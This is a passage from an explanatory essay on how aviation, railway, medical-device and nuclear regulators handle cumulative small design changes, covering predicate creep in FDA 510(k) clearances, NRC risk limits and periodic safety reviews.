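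Another difficulty is that other companies also modify aircraft, often under supplemental type certificates, which approve a change to someone else's design. According to the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024), modifications that depend on each other must be evaluated as one change. If each could be installed alone, the installer must check that they are compatible, but the standards for one do not depend on the others. Ric Peri of the Aircraft Electronics Association, a committee member, asked for guidance on how companies that modify aircraft can evaluate a change when they lack some of the critical data.

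### What the FAA's committee recommended

Congress ordered a review of the changed product rule in 2020, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. An international group of aviation authorities reported first, and in April 2024 the FAA set up the committee to work on the group's recommendations. The voting members came from manufacturers, companies that modify aircraft, and trade associations. Staff from the FAA and foreign authorities were observers.

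In December 2024 the committee endorsed the existing way of counting earlier changes when deciding whether a new one is significant. In its example, a manufacturer lengthens an aircraft and makes it 9 percent heavier, then replaces the cockpit displays, then adds another 10 percent to the weight. Neither of the first two changes updates the standards. The FAA would have to consider a 19 percent increase, because the new displays had no effect on the standards for loads and structure. The committee described 10 percent as the historical line between significant and not significant changes, so the first increase would not be significant on its own.

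The committee may have made it easier to reset the count. Under the circular, the count restarts when the standards for the area are upgraded. The committee would restart it at the last significant change to that area or the last update to the latest standards. A significant change usually brings the area up to the latest standards, but an exception can leave an old standard in place, as on the X-200. Read literally, the committee's version would restart the count in that case and the circular's would not.

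The addendum of July 2026 deals with the definition of a significant change. The existing definition has the FAA consider a change "in the context of" all previous relevant changes. The committee found this confusing and proposed that the assessment include "accounting for all previous relevant design changes to the baseline product". This makes it clearer that earlier changes must be counted, but does not settle the question of the reset.

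The main disagreement was about substantial changes, which require a new certificate. Applicants had usually compared a proposed design with the baseline product, which may itself be the result of many changes. The international authorities said the original intent was to compare it with the original configuration, or with a later one that had been through a complete investigation of compliance. They called this baseline the reference type design. Only a new investigation of the whole aircraft would reset it.

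The committee was "generally not in favor" of a reference type design that differed from the baseline product. It thought the authorities' version would discourage manufacturers from making changes that required a complete investigation and so hold back product development. It also reported how much some designs had already changed. The Piper Cub's thrust rose by 188 percent under a single type certificate. Some versions of the Cessna 560XL had up to 87 percent more weight or thrust than the initial certificate allowed, with a fuselage and wingspan about 20 percent longer. The Airbus single-aisle family gained about 30 percent. None of these cases led to a substantially complete investigation.

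The committee concluded from this range that no single percentage could work for every aircraft. That is fair, since a more powerful engine in a light aircraft may leave most of the structure and systems unchanged. But the figures also show how much change can accumulate when nobody has to compare the aircraft with the original. The committee acknowledged that applicants had sometimes failed to consider the substantial-change rule at all.

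It proposed a new test with five characteristics. An airliner would need a new certificate if at least three of them changed enough:

- the main physical configuration or overall construction;
- the airframe, for example a fuselage more than 40 percent longer or a wing area more than 30 percent larger;
- the aircraft's systems, if the changes extensively affect its architecture or the way the crew interacts with it;
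- the principle of propulsion;
- thrust or maximum take-off weight, by more than 45 percent.

This would let the FAA count different kinds of changes together, which the significance test mostly does not do, but the measure is coarse. An aircraft 44 percent heavier and 39 percent longer, with 29 percent more wing area, would trigger none of these thresholds. One twice as heavy and twice as long might trigger only two. The committee answers that increases on this scale require other design changes, which would trigger the remaining characteristics. That is plausible for a very large increase but less so for one just below the thresholds.

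The committee also asked for relief for existing aircraft. It expected many approved products to be very near or over the new threshold for a substantial change. It wanted a five-year transition, exceptions for changes such as safety improvements, and permission for products near or over the threshold to grow by up to another 10 percent in each measured characteristic. It reasoned that a manufacturer might abandon a useful improvement if making it meant recertifying the whole aircraft. Any cumulative limit has this drawback, and the exception for safety improvements addresses it directly. The 10 percent allowance is harder to justify on those grounds because it is not confined to safety improvements.

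By 2026 the committee had moved partway towards the authorities' position. In 2024 it wanted to let manufacturers establish additional reference designs that met some older standards, as long as they achieved the safety objectives of the latest ones. In the FAA addendum it accepted that a new reference design must meet a single dated set of standards across the whole aircraft, with no exceptions for older standards. This requirement makes a reset more demanding and gives it a clear meaning. One type certificate could still contain several reference designs.

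One draft in the addendum also limits the comparison to significant changes. In the 2024 draft, any major change could lead to a new certificate if the resulting aircraft differed enough from the reference design. If the FAA adopted the newer draft, a small change soon after an upgrade could take an aircraft past the threshold for a new certificate without anyone checking, because the count towards significance would have just restarted.

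The gap between an aircraft and current requirements can grow even if the aircraft stays the same, because the standards also change. Under the current rule, the FAA considers a change in the context of previous changes and of "all related revisions to the applicable regulations". Under the circular, however, a newer standard's importance cannot make a change significant.

The international authorities wanted newer standards to count in deciding whether a change was significant. They argued that if a manufacturer redesigns a wing after the fuel tank standard has become stricter, the assumptions behind the original approval may no longer be valid. The committee disagreed and recommended removing the reference to revised regulations. It knew of no case in which a newer standard had made an otherwise insignificant change significant, and it feared that authorities would make arbitrary and inconsistent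 decisions about which standards were important enough. Finding a change significant because of one new standard would also require compliance with the latest version of every other standard for the affected area, which could make a modest improvement too expensive.

The committee instead proposed barring applicants from using an older standard that the FAA found inadequate. This would deal with a known weakness in one standard without reopening the others. It would not take account of many older standards that were each still adequate but together left the aircraft well behind a new design.

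No voting member rejected either report. Twelve members agreed with the 2024 report as written, 11 agreed with comments, and two did not return a ballot. Sixteen agreed with the 2026 report as written, six were recorded as agreeing "with comment or exception", and one did not return a ballot. Several of the 2024 comments were requests for more work or for protection of existing aircraft. Brian Richardet of Textron Aviation complained that the committee had revised the report until days before the vote, leaving too little time for a full review. The main opposition on substance came from the international authorities, which had no vote.

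The FAA responded to the 2024 report in July 2025 by asking for clearer definitions, a process for identifying affected areas, and more work on exceptions and documentation. It also said that an area counts as affected even if the applicant can show compliance by extrapolating from old data. The committee accepted this in 2026 and proposed that any area whose status remained uncertain after investigation should count as affected. This would bring more earlier changes into the cumulative count, because an earlier change is relevant only if it lies in the affected area.

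### Additionality on European railways

The EU has a broader and less precise version of the same idea. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013 covers technical, operational and organisational changes to the railway system. The organisation proposing a change, such as a train operator or track manager, first decides whether it affects safety. If it does, and no national rule defines a significant change, the proposer uses expert judgement to decide whether the change is significant. A significant change must go through the regulation's full risk management process, and an independent body must assess how the proposer has applied it. For other changes, the proposer must keep documents justifying its decision.

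The proposer considers six criteria. Five concern the change itself: the worst credible consequence of a failure, how novel the change is, how complex it is, how hard it would be to monitor, and how hard it would be to reverse. Under the sixth, additionality, the proposer takes into account all recent safety-related changes to the same system that it did not judge to be significant. The EU amended the regulation in 2015, mainly to revise the numerical targets for technical failures, and kept this criterion.

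Additionality can cover changes of different kinds. Suppose a train operator shortens its stops at stations, later gives drivers the task of closing the doors, and then proposes to remove staff from the platforms. These changes have no common unit, but each affects the chance that a closing door will trap a passenger without anyone noticing. An expert who considered only the last proposal might assume that the driver had enough time to check the doors, and miss that the earlier changes had weakened that safeguard.

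This flexibility leaves much to the proposer's judgement. The regulation does not define "recent" and sets no threshold for the combined effect, so two experts could look back over different periods and reach different conclusions about the same change. The proposer also defines the system under assessment, and if it draws the boundary around the doors alone, the removal of platform staff may look like a change to a different system. Railway proposers make the first judgement about their own earlier decisions, whereas in aviation the FAA makes the final classification.

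The count includes only changes that were not judged significant, so a significant change drops out once it has been through the full process. This implies a reset, which is reasonable if the assessment covered the system as it then stood, including the small changes already made. If the assessment covered only the new change, the earlier ones may never have been assessed together, and they should stay in the count for as long as they can be called recent.

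## Comparing with the last cleared version: medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks manufacturers to compare each changed medical device with the last version the agency cleared. The usual route to the US market is a notification called a 510(k). The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an earlier device that is legally on the market. Roughly, this means the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. Chains of predicates can go back to devices sold before 28 May 1976, when the present system began. Congress intended the riskiest devices to go instead through premarket approval, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

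### When a changed device needs a new submission

A manufacturer that changes a cleared device must submit a new 510(k) if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change to its intended use. Otherwise it records its reasons and makes the change. The manufacturer decides whether to submit, much as a nuclear operator decides under 10 CFR 50.59, but the operator compares each change with the plant as it now stands. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) recommends that manufacturers compare the changed device each time with the "original device", normally the one in their most recently cleared 510(k). They may make several changes without a submission, but should submit when the "cumulative effect of individual changes triggers the regulatory threshold for submission". The threshold is legally binding, although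 the guidance is not.

The 1997 version of the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* already called for a submission when "the sum of the incremental changes" exceeded the threshold. It was less clear about changes made at the same time, which manufacturers were to assess separately. Under the 2017 version, manufacturers assess such changes both separately and together.

A new submission is likely to be necessary if the comparison shows a significant new risk or a significant change to an existing one. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, customers complain that a device heats fluid too slowly, so the manufacturer fits a more powerful heater. The worst possible burn is now more severe, and the risk before safeguards rises from "tolerable but undesirable" to "unacceptable" on the manufacturer's scale. The manufacturer has to submit even if new safeguards would bring the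 risk back down. A significant improvement in safety also needs a submission.

The fixed baseline makes little difference in a case like this. If the manufacturer had raised the temperature in three steps, the step that made the risk unacceptable would have needed a submission whichever earlier version the manufacturer compared it with. The baseline matters more when the risk stays within one category, because three small rises in severity may add up to a major one.

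In another of the examples, a manufacturer sells a cannula, a tube for heart-lung bypass, with a coated steel guidewire. The FDA cleared it in 2010, and the manufacturer changed the layout of the label in 2012. In 2020 the supplier stops making the coated wire, and the manufacturer wants to use an uncoated one, which is also slightly thinner. In its assessment, the manufacturer lists both the new label and the new wire as differences from the 2010 version. It concludes that no submission is necessary, because the tips of the old wire were already uncoated, an earlier cleared cannula had an uncoated wire, and tests found no problems. If the manufacturer later made the wire itself thinner, it would have to count that reduction together with the loss of the coating.

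The manufacturer must keep a record of each such decision. According to the FDA, the record should describe the change and the reason for it, compare the device with the most recently cleared version, and explain the conclusion well enough for an investigator to follow. Ticking "yes" or "no" on the agency's flowcharts is not enough. In February 2026 the FDA replaced the quality rules that required these records with a regulation based on the international standard ISO 13485, which it considers substantially similar to the old rules.

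These records contain much of the running account that nuclear operators did not want to produce, showing how far the product has moved since it was last cleared. But the manufacturer keeps them in its own files unless an investigator asks for them. If the manufacturer does submit a new 510(k), it should also describe earlier changes it did not submit, but only those at the level of detail used in the first submission. For example, the FDA would expect the new submission to mention a new warning on the label but not new resistors on a circuit board.

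The cumulative effect of changes is harder to assess for software. *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (FDA, 2017), which uses the same baseline, states that traditional statistics cannot give the probability of a software failure, so manufacturers may have to judge the risk by its severity alone. A hundred small edits could make a failure more likely without making the worst failure more severe, and a test based on severity would miss the increase. The FDA partly addresses this by warning that a complete rewrite of a core algorithm may need a submission even if the claimed performance and the risks stay the same.

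### The draft that Congress withdrew

The FDA had tried to tighten its guidance earlier. In a 2010 review, it was concerned that manufacturers were submitting changes that did significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but not those that could. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, the agency's July 2011 draft could have significantly increased the number of submissions.

Manufacturers objected strongly. A survey by their trade association, AdvaMed, predicted 300 to 500 percent more submissions (Morgan Lewis, 2012). One critic, quoted by the professional society RAPS, complained that the draft freed no changes from review but would require a 510(k) for many that companies had documented internally. In July 2012 Congress ordered the FDA to withdraw the draft, return to the 1997 guidance and report to Congress before proposing anything new. The agency reported in 2014, published a new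 draft in 2016 and completed it in October 2017. The law firm Sidley found that the final version closely followed the 1997 guidance in several fundamental respects.

The survey was the industry's forecast of its own costs, so the figure deserves some caution. The cumulative comparison remained after the dispute because the guidance that Congress restored already included it. Congress did not change the baseline, but it stopped the FDA from lowering the threshold in practice. A higher threshold lets more changes build up before the agency sees any of them.

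### How each clearance resets the baseline

Each new clearance resets the baseline for judging later changes. The FDA's 2017 guidance illustrates this with an imaginary "Device ABC", made of plates and screws. The agency clears the device in 2010, again with updated plates in 2012, and again with updated screws in 2014. When a new owner changes the company name on the label, it compares the device only with the 2014 version, so the updates to the plates and screws no longer count as changes.

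Restarting the count of changes at each clearance would not be a problem if the FDA examined the whole device against a fixed standard each time. For aircraft, the count restarts when the affected area has to meet newer standards. For devices, the FDA may restart it after finding the new version equivalent to a predicate, which can be the manufacturer's previous version or a competitor's device. The predicate may have passed only because it resembled something older. The rule on cumulative changes therefore limits how much a device can change before the FDA reviews it, but not how much it can change over several clearances.

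Researchers call the result predicate creep. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, describes it as a cycle of clearances in which each device differs slightly from its predicate, for example in its materials, its power source or the part of the body it treats.

The purpose of a device can change greatly in only two steps. *Left to Their Own Devices*, a critique of US device review, traces the predicates of a test that the FDA cleared in 2008 to identify where a cancer began. Its predicate, from 2005, was software that helped to diagnose autoimmune disorders, and the predicate for that software was a 1995 system for detecting illegal drugs. All three used a computer to compare samples with a database. The example does not show that the cancer test harmed anyone.

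*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traces the predicates of all 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. It covers 771 links between 477 different meshes, but some chains stop early because public records did not name the predicate. A regulator or surgeon who wanted to compare a new mesh with its earliest ancestor could not always identify that ancestor.

Some evidence also suggests that the FDA has not become more lenient. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, a study of devices cleared in 2020, compared the texts describing devices and their predicates. The results suggested that the standard for equivalence had not changed since 2003, if similar wording is a good sign of similar devices. This is evidence against the claim that devices now differ more from their predicates than they used to, but it does not rule out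 predicate creep, in which small differences accumulate over successive clearances.

### The metal-on-metal hip

The best-known case is the DePuy ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves in a metal cup. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. Congress wanted high-risk devices like this one to go through premarket approval, but the FDA had not finished moving older types of high-risk device to that process, and at the end of 2012 it still accepted 510(k)s for 19 of those types.

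In September of that year, the Australian joint registry reported that surgeons were replacing an unusually high number of these hips. By 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the share replaced within five years at about 13 percent, more than four times the figure for all hip replacements combined. DePuy withdrew the hip in Australia in 2009, citing falling demand, and recalled it worldwide in 2010. In May 2011, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012), the FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to study how their products performed in patients.

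Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, used FDA documents to trace the hip's predicates back more than five decades. They found 95 different devices, including 52 versions of the cup and 15 femoral heads and sleeves. Many had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and some had already gone out of use because of poor results. UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) explains that a recalled device could still serve as a predicate unless the FDA had formally removed it from the market or a court had ruled against it.

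The study shows that a high-risk implant could be cleared through a chain of comparisons spanning decades without anyone testing it in patients. It is weaker evidence that accumulated changes caused the failures. The researchers chose a device that had already failed and did not compare its ancestry with that of a successful hip implant. The 95 devices also formed a branching family rather than a sequence of 95 changes, because a manufacturer could claim equivalence to parts of several predicates. The fault could have come from one of the last design decisions, or from combining parts that had worked well separately.

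In a passage quoted by RAPS, the paper argued that a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, because the high failure rate was visible in the Australian registry after nine months. That remedy does not depend on accumulation, since a trial would have helped whether the hip had 95 ancestors or one, but predicate creep explains why no trial was required.

### What the recall studies measured

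Two studies published together in January 2023 looked for a wider pattern. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined 156 devices that the FDA had cleared through a 510(k) and that were under Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Class I, the most serious category, indicates a high probability of serious harm or death. Of these devices, 44.1 percent had used predicates with Class I recalls of their own, and 48.1 percent later became predicates for newer devices.

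The researchers also found that devices with recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall as devices whose predicates had no recalls, MedTech Dive reported. Kushal Kadakia, the lead author, called the use of recalled predicates a loophole that increased the risk to patients. The researchers said that closing it would take an act of Congress, according to Medical Xpress (2023).

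This is a large difference, but it fits at least three explanations. A new device may inherit a specific defect from its predicate. Both may belong to a type that often fails, such as complicated machines for very sick patients, and would each be at risk even with no shared design. Or small differences may have accumulated along the chain. The study measured whether recalls clustered among related devices, which supports the first two explanations at least as well as the third. To test for accumulation, researchers would have to compare devices of similar type and risk, and check whether recalls became more common the further a device was from a tested ancestor.

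The other study, *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart and colleagues, 2023), comes a little closer. It examined devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. Devices were significantly more likely to be recalled if their predicates had three or more ongoing recalls, or if they cited several predicates. The University of Minnesota suggested that unusual combinations of devices might affect safety in unexpected ways, which would be an interaction between changes. However, Everhart and colleagues called the work exploratory, and a manufacturer may cite several predicates because its device is complicated.

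Comparing recall rates for the 510(k) and premarket approval does not settle the question either. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, reviewed 28,556 devices from 2008 to 2017. Devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the hazard of a recall and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall compared with 510(k) devices. But 97 percent of recalled devices came through a 510(k), because that route is much more common. Premarket approval is stricter but also handles the more dangerous devices, so its higher recall rate does not mean that stricter review makes devices less safe. The higher rate does make it hard to use recalls as evidence that chains of equivalence are the main problem.

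Serious recalls are also uncommon in some fields. In *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) found recalls for 197 of 3,194 devices cleared from 2008 to 2023, but only 11 were Class I. Even at six times that rate, most devices would have no serious recall.

### Heart devices and their supplements

Small changes also accumulate under premarket approval. To change an approved device, a manufacturer files a supplement to the original approval, and the evidence it has to provide depends on the change. *FDA Approval of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices via Original and Supplement Premarket Approval Pathways* (Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim, 2014) counted the supplements for pacemakers, implanted defibrillators and related devices from 1979 to 2012.

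The researchers found 77 original approvals and 5,829 supplements, with a median of 50 supplements per original. About 37 percent of the supplements changed the design, an average of about 28 design changes per original approval. The approvals stayed in use through successive supplements for a median of 15 years. The researchers also looked at 64 supplements from 2010 to 2012 in the category for significant changes, and only 15 included new clinical data.

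This study shows the scale of accumulation better than the hip study does, because it covers a whole class of devices rather than one that failed. It also shows that changes can accumulate without manufacturers hiding them, since the FDA approved every supplement. A doctor implanting one of these devices might be relying on a clinical trial of a model many versions older. But the researchers counted changes and evidence, not injuries, so the study doesn't show whether devices with more supplements failed more often. Many changes to a pacemaker, such as a new battery, can be tested well in a laboratory, and some of the 28 will have corrected faults.

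### The call to replace the 510(k), and the replies

In the same week as the FDA's draft of July 2011, the Institute of Medicine published *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*, which the agency had commissioned. After reviewing the law, the history of the 510(k) and the available data, an expert committee concluded that comparing a device with a predicate generally did not evaluate its safety and effectiveness. It advised replacing the process instead of repairing it. The committee considered the performance data too poor to tell whether cleared devices were generally unsafe.

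The FDA rejected the main recommendation and kept the 510(k). Part of its argument is that manufacturers' internal controls apply to every change, whether or not the agency reviews it. At an FDA webinar in 2017, Rebecca Nipper, one of the officials presenting the new guidance, said the agency wanted flexibility, with oversight only when necessary, so patients could get improved devices sooner. Some critics also see value in the 510(k) process. Pinar Karaca-Mandic, a co-author of the study by Everhart and colleagues, told the University of Minnesota that the process encouraged innovation and competition and needed more guidance rather than abolition.

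The argument about delay is strong for a single improvement to a well-understood device, but much less persuasive for a high-risk implant with no clinical evidence of its own. In 2016 the FDA eventually ordered manufacturers of metal-on-metal total hips to obtain premarket approval, which closed the route the ASR XL had used, but only for that type of device.

### Changes approved in advance for AI-enabled devices

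Devices that use AI make the question more pressing because a manufacturer may retrain the software many times. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) matched those on the US market, nearly all of which came through a 510(k), to FDA recall records in November 2024. Recalls were uncommon, tended to come soon after clearance and mostly involved products without clinical validation. This suggests that weak initial testing was a bigger problem than accumulated changes, although many of the devices were too new to have changed much. The paper suggests time-limited clearances that would lapse unless the manufacturer supplied confirming data.

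Since the end of 2022, US law has also let the FDA authorise a series of future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. In its guidance for AI-enabled devices, which it reissued in August 2025, the agency asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. The manufacturer compares the device with each individual change to the unchanged device, and considers how the changes affect one another and what they do collectively. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol.

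This moves the cumulative assessment to before any loss has occurred. Its value depends on how the protocol defines an acceptable update. Suppose the authorised software detects 92 percent of tumours. If each retrained version may be up to one percentage point worse than the one before, five updates could reduce detection to 87 percent. Requiring every version to detect at least 91 percent would limit the total loss to one point, however often the manufacturer retrains the software. A plan can therefore allow a moving baseline even though the FDA reviewed the whole plan.

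Congress put one limit on predicate chains. If a device has a predetermined change control plan, only the version from before the planned changes can serve as a predicate for another device. A competitor therefore cannot claim equivalence to software that has been through twenty updates the FDA did not review individually. But if the manufacturer later obtains a new clearance for the updated version, that version can become a predicate.

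## Capping total risk and re-examining the whole at intervals

The rules described so far for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways and medical devices all start from a proposed change. Someone has to notice the change, classify it correctly and, where earlier changes count, find out what those were. A regulator can instead start from the system as it is, either by limiting its total risk or by requiring its operator to re-examine all of it every few years.

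The best argument for re-examining the whole plant at intervals is that it can catch changes that engineers wrongly screened out. Nobody evaluated those changes, but a team that compares the plant with its documents can still find them. The team can also take account of changes that nobody proposed. Pipes corrode, experienced staff retire, and geologists discover that earthquakes are more likely than the designers thought. An operator would not submit any of these for approval, but they can all reduce the margin.

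Recalculating the risk of the whole plant also helps when changes multiply or interact, because analysts don't have to know which changes affect each other, as they would if they added up the changes separately. This works only if the model includes the parts that the changes affect.

### Core damage frequency

The main US measure of a reactor's total risk is its core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per year that would seriously damage the fuel. Analysts estimate it with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of the whole plant. They list the events that could start an accident, then estimate how often each one happens and how likely the equipment and staff are to then fail to keep the core cool.

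Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 50 years. The probability that both of its emergency generators then fail is 1 in 1,000, and the probability that nobody restores power in time is 1 in 10. Multiplying the three figures gives 2 accidents per million years of operation. Analysts do the same for fires, broken pipes, earthquakes and other causes, then add up the results, which in this example total 40 accidents per million years.

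The NRC uses this figure as a stand-in for the risk that an accident will eventually give someone near the plant a fatal cancer. Its 1986 safety goals set the acceptable level of that risk at 0.1 percent of the other risks people face. A second measure, the large early release frequency, covers accidents that release radioactive material before people nearby can be protected. The limits for this measure are ten times lower.

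### What Regulatory Guide 1.174 allows

The limits are in the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174. The agency issued the first version in 1998, and its list of guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, still gave the 2018 revision as the latest in February 2026. Operators can use the guide when they ask the NRC to approve a change and want to support the request with risk estimates. How large an increase the NRC will consider depends on the plant's total:

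| Increase in core damage frequency, per million reactor-years | Condition on the plant's total | NRC's position |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 (10⁻⁶ a year) | The operator need not calculate it | Will consider the change |
| 1 to 10 | Below 100 (10⁻⁴ a year) | Will consider the change |
| More than 10 (10⁻⁵ a year) | Any | Will not normally consider the change |

Even when the estimated risk is low enough, a change can be approved only if it also complies with the regulations, leaves sufficient safety margins and preserves defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection in case one fails. The operator must monitor the results afterwards.

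Suppose the plant in the example wants to test its generators less often, and this makes it 2.5 times as likely that both will fail. Accidents that begin with a loss of outside power rise from 2 to 5 per million years, and the plant's total rises from 40 to 43. The increase of 3 is in the middle row of the table, and the total is well below 100, so the NRC will consider the request.

A few years later the operator wants to reorganise the team that restores power, which would double the probability that power comes back too late. In the original plant this would have added 2 accidents per million years. It would now add 5, because the generators are less reliable, and bring the total to 48. If each change were assessed against the original plant, the two increases would add up to 5, but the real increase is 8. The calculation for the second request includes this interaction because the operator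 has to calculate the risk for the plant as it now is.

A third change, to a different system, adds another 3, bringing the total increase to 11. The NRC would not normally have considered an increase of that size in a single request, so splitting a change can still help an operator, as it can under the dose rule in 10 CFR 50.59. Unlike that rule, though, the limit on total risk eventually stops the series. If every change added 3, the plant would reach 100 after 20 changes, and the NRC would no longer consider another of that size.

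The limit of 100 is less strict for very small changes. From a total of 40, an operator could make 60 changes that each added 0.9 and reach 94 without having to calculate the total for any of them. The NRC does not rule out such changes even above 100, but if there are signs that the total is considerably higher, it wants the operator to concentrate on reducing the risk. The agency also describes the lines between the rows as "intentionally blurry", because the estimates are not exact enough to be the only basis for a decision.

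The NRC considered in principle a more permissive system that would let operators drop any measure not needed for adequate protection of the public, if the measure did little to reduce risk or cost too much for its benefit. It chose instead to allow only small increases in risk, because the estimates were uncertain and new safety problems kept emerging, even in a mature industry.

### Keeping track of earlier changes

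Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, each increase in risk is measured from the current plant, so the baseline moves as the plant changes. Past losses of margin show up in the total risk. This works only if the risk model matches the plant, and the NRC expects the model to include earlier changes to the licence and measures the operator took voluntarily.

An operator has to report separately any change that it has submitted to the NRC for review but not yet added to its risk model. For each change, it gives the calculated effect on risk, the equipment affected, any qualitative arguments, and any compensating measures it promised. When a result comes close to a limit, the operator should also describe the cumulative effect of previous changes and the trend in total risk. According to the NRC, this helps show that the operator is using its risk model to reduce risk, not just to justify repeated increases.

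This is close to the running account that the NRC proposed for 10 CFR 50.59 in 1998 and then dropped. But the separate list covers only changes sent to the agency for approval. A change the operator made alone enters the total only when someone updates the model, and only if the model is detailed enough to reflect it. New bearings might make a pump fail more often, for example, but the total will stay the same if the analysts use an industry average for pumps of that type.

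The guide also lets operators combine several changes in one request and count their net effect on risk, within limits. An operator should not offset an increase in risk from a fairly likely event, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, with a decrease in risk from an unlikely one, such as an earthquake.

### Why the NRC kept these limits out of 50.59

In 1999 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) declined to use these figures to define a "minimal" increase under 10 CFR 50.59, partly because the rule and the guide measure different things. The NRC had built the 50.59 process around design-basis events, the accidents analysed in the safety report, for which engineers use pessimistic assumptions to show that the safety equipment is adequate. Core damage frequency, which the guide uses, estimates how often that equipment would fail to prevent core damage.

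A change can therefore do badly on one measure and well on the other. It might double the frequency of an accident in the safety report but hardly affect core damage frequency, because several other systems would also have to fail. Or it might weaken a backup pump that the design-basis analysis does not rely on, which would raise total risk without meeting any of the 50.59 criteria. The NRC's reasoning was sound, but the second case is a good reason to check total risk as well as the criteria.

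The agency has since changed its position. In July 2026 it proposed, in the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, to let operators use core damage frequency to show that a change increases the likelihood of accidents or equipment malfunctions no more than minimally. It argued that risk models had matured since 1999 and that the agency already relied on them for fire protection, maintenance and inspections. The other 50.59 criteria would stay, and operators could still use qualitative judgement instead. At a public meeting in August, the NRC estimated that it would issue the final rule in December 2026.

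The proposed figures appear in the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the experts who advise the agency. Each change would have to add less than 0.5 accidents per million reactor-years, and the cumulative risk would have to stay below 100 accidents per million reactor-years. If the cumulative risk started at 40, an operator could make about 120 changes of almost the maximum size before reaching the limit. That is a high limit, but the existing criteria for accident frequency and equipment malfunctions set no limit on a series of changes. The new test would be optional, so it would apply only to changes that operators chose to justify with it.

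The committee supported the proposal, with reservations. The draft guidance covers risk models in detail but has little on how an operator should decide whether a change preserves safety margins and defence in depth. NRC staff now check those judgements when they review a request under Regulatory Guide 1.174. Under the proposal, the operator would make them alone, so the committee advised the NRC to focus its early inspections on them.

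For some new reactors, the risk model is already much closer to being the baseline. The NRC's draft *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (2025) explained that the 50.59 criteria may not suit plants whose licences rest largely on a probabilistic risk assessment. The agency endorsed alternative criteria for these plants and issued the final guide in June 2026.

### The ten-yearly safety review

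Most countries with nuclear power also re-examine each plant at intervals. The IAEA's *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) describes a review of all important aspects of safety, typically every ten years. The operator carries it out and the national regulator assesses the results. It covers 14 subjects, including the plant's design, the actual condition of its equipment, ageing, accident analysis and how the organisation is run. The reviewers then consider the findings together, because several individually tolerable weaknesses may be unacceptable in combination.

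To account for accumulated modifications, the reviewers check whether the documents still describe the real plant and whether the accident analysis is still valid for it. A review of this kind at Palisades, the Michigan plant in the first section, should have covered the total load on the emergency generators, even if no single pump had seemed important enough to prompt a check.

The review also compares the plant with current standards. The IAEA's 2025 draft revision of the guide keeps this comparison, with the aim of maintaining a high level of safety throughout the plant's life. The operator identifies the gaps, judges how much they matter and proposes reasonably practicable improvements, but an old plant does not have to meet every new standard. An aircraft manufacturer has to address newer standards only when it proposes a large enough change, whereas a periodic review takes place on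 a set schedule and so covers even plants that have not changed.

The European Union's amended nuclear safety directive of 2014 (2014/87/Euratom) requires operators to reassess their plants at least every ten years, to confirm that they comply with their current design basis and to look for further improvements. In France, where operating licences have no fixed end date, the regulator also uses the ten-yearly review to set conditions for the next decade.

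The French reviews show that the method can lead to substantial safety improvements. In 2021 the regulator set the conditions under which the 32 oldest reactors could run beyond 40 years. It required the operator, EDF, to bring them closer to the newest French design, for example by adding equipment to keep a molten core inside the containment building. These improvements came from comparing old reactors with a modern one, not from discovering that small modifications had used up a margin, so they are weaker evidence of how well reviewers detect accumulated changes.

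### Why the United States does not require one

The NRC does not require periodic safety reviews, arguing that its continuous oversight serves the same purpose. Inspectors work at every plant, operators update their safety reports and monitor how well maintenance works, and the agency studies new problems as they arise and can order changes. When it wrote its licence renewal rules in the 1990s, it started from the principle that this process keeps existing plants acceptably safe, with the possible exception of some effects of ageing. A renewal review therefore concentrates on ageing and does not reopen the whole design.

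Continuous oversight is faster than periodic review. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the NRC ordered US plants to make improvements within a year, without waiting for a ten-yearly review. The NRC has also sometimes looked at whole plants. In 1988 it asked every operator to search for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and they identified several hundred possible improvements.

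The US system does not require anyone to put all the findings together at regular intervals and explain how far the plant is from current standards. The NRC can impose newer standards on an existing plant, but unless adequate protection is at stake, it generally has to show that the gain in safety is substantial and justifies the cost. This protects operators from constantly changing demands, but it also means that a long list of small gaps may never be considered as a whole.

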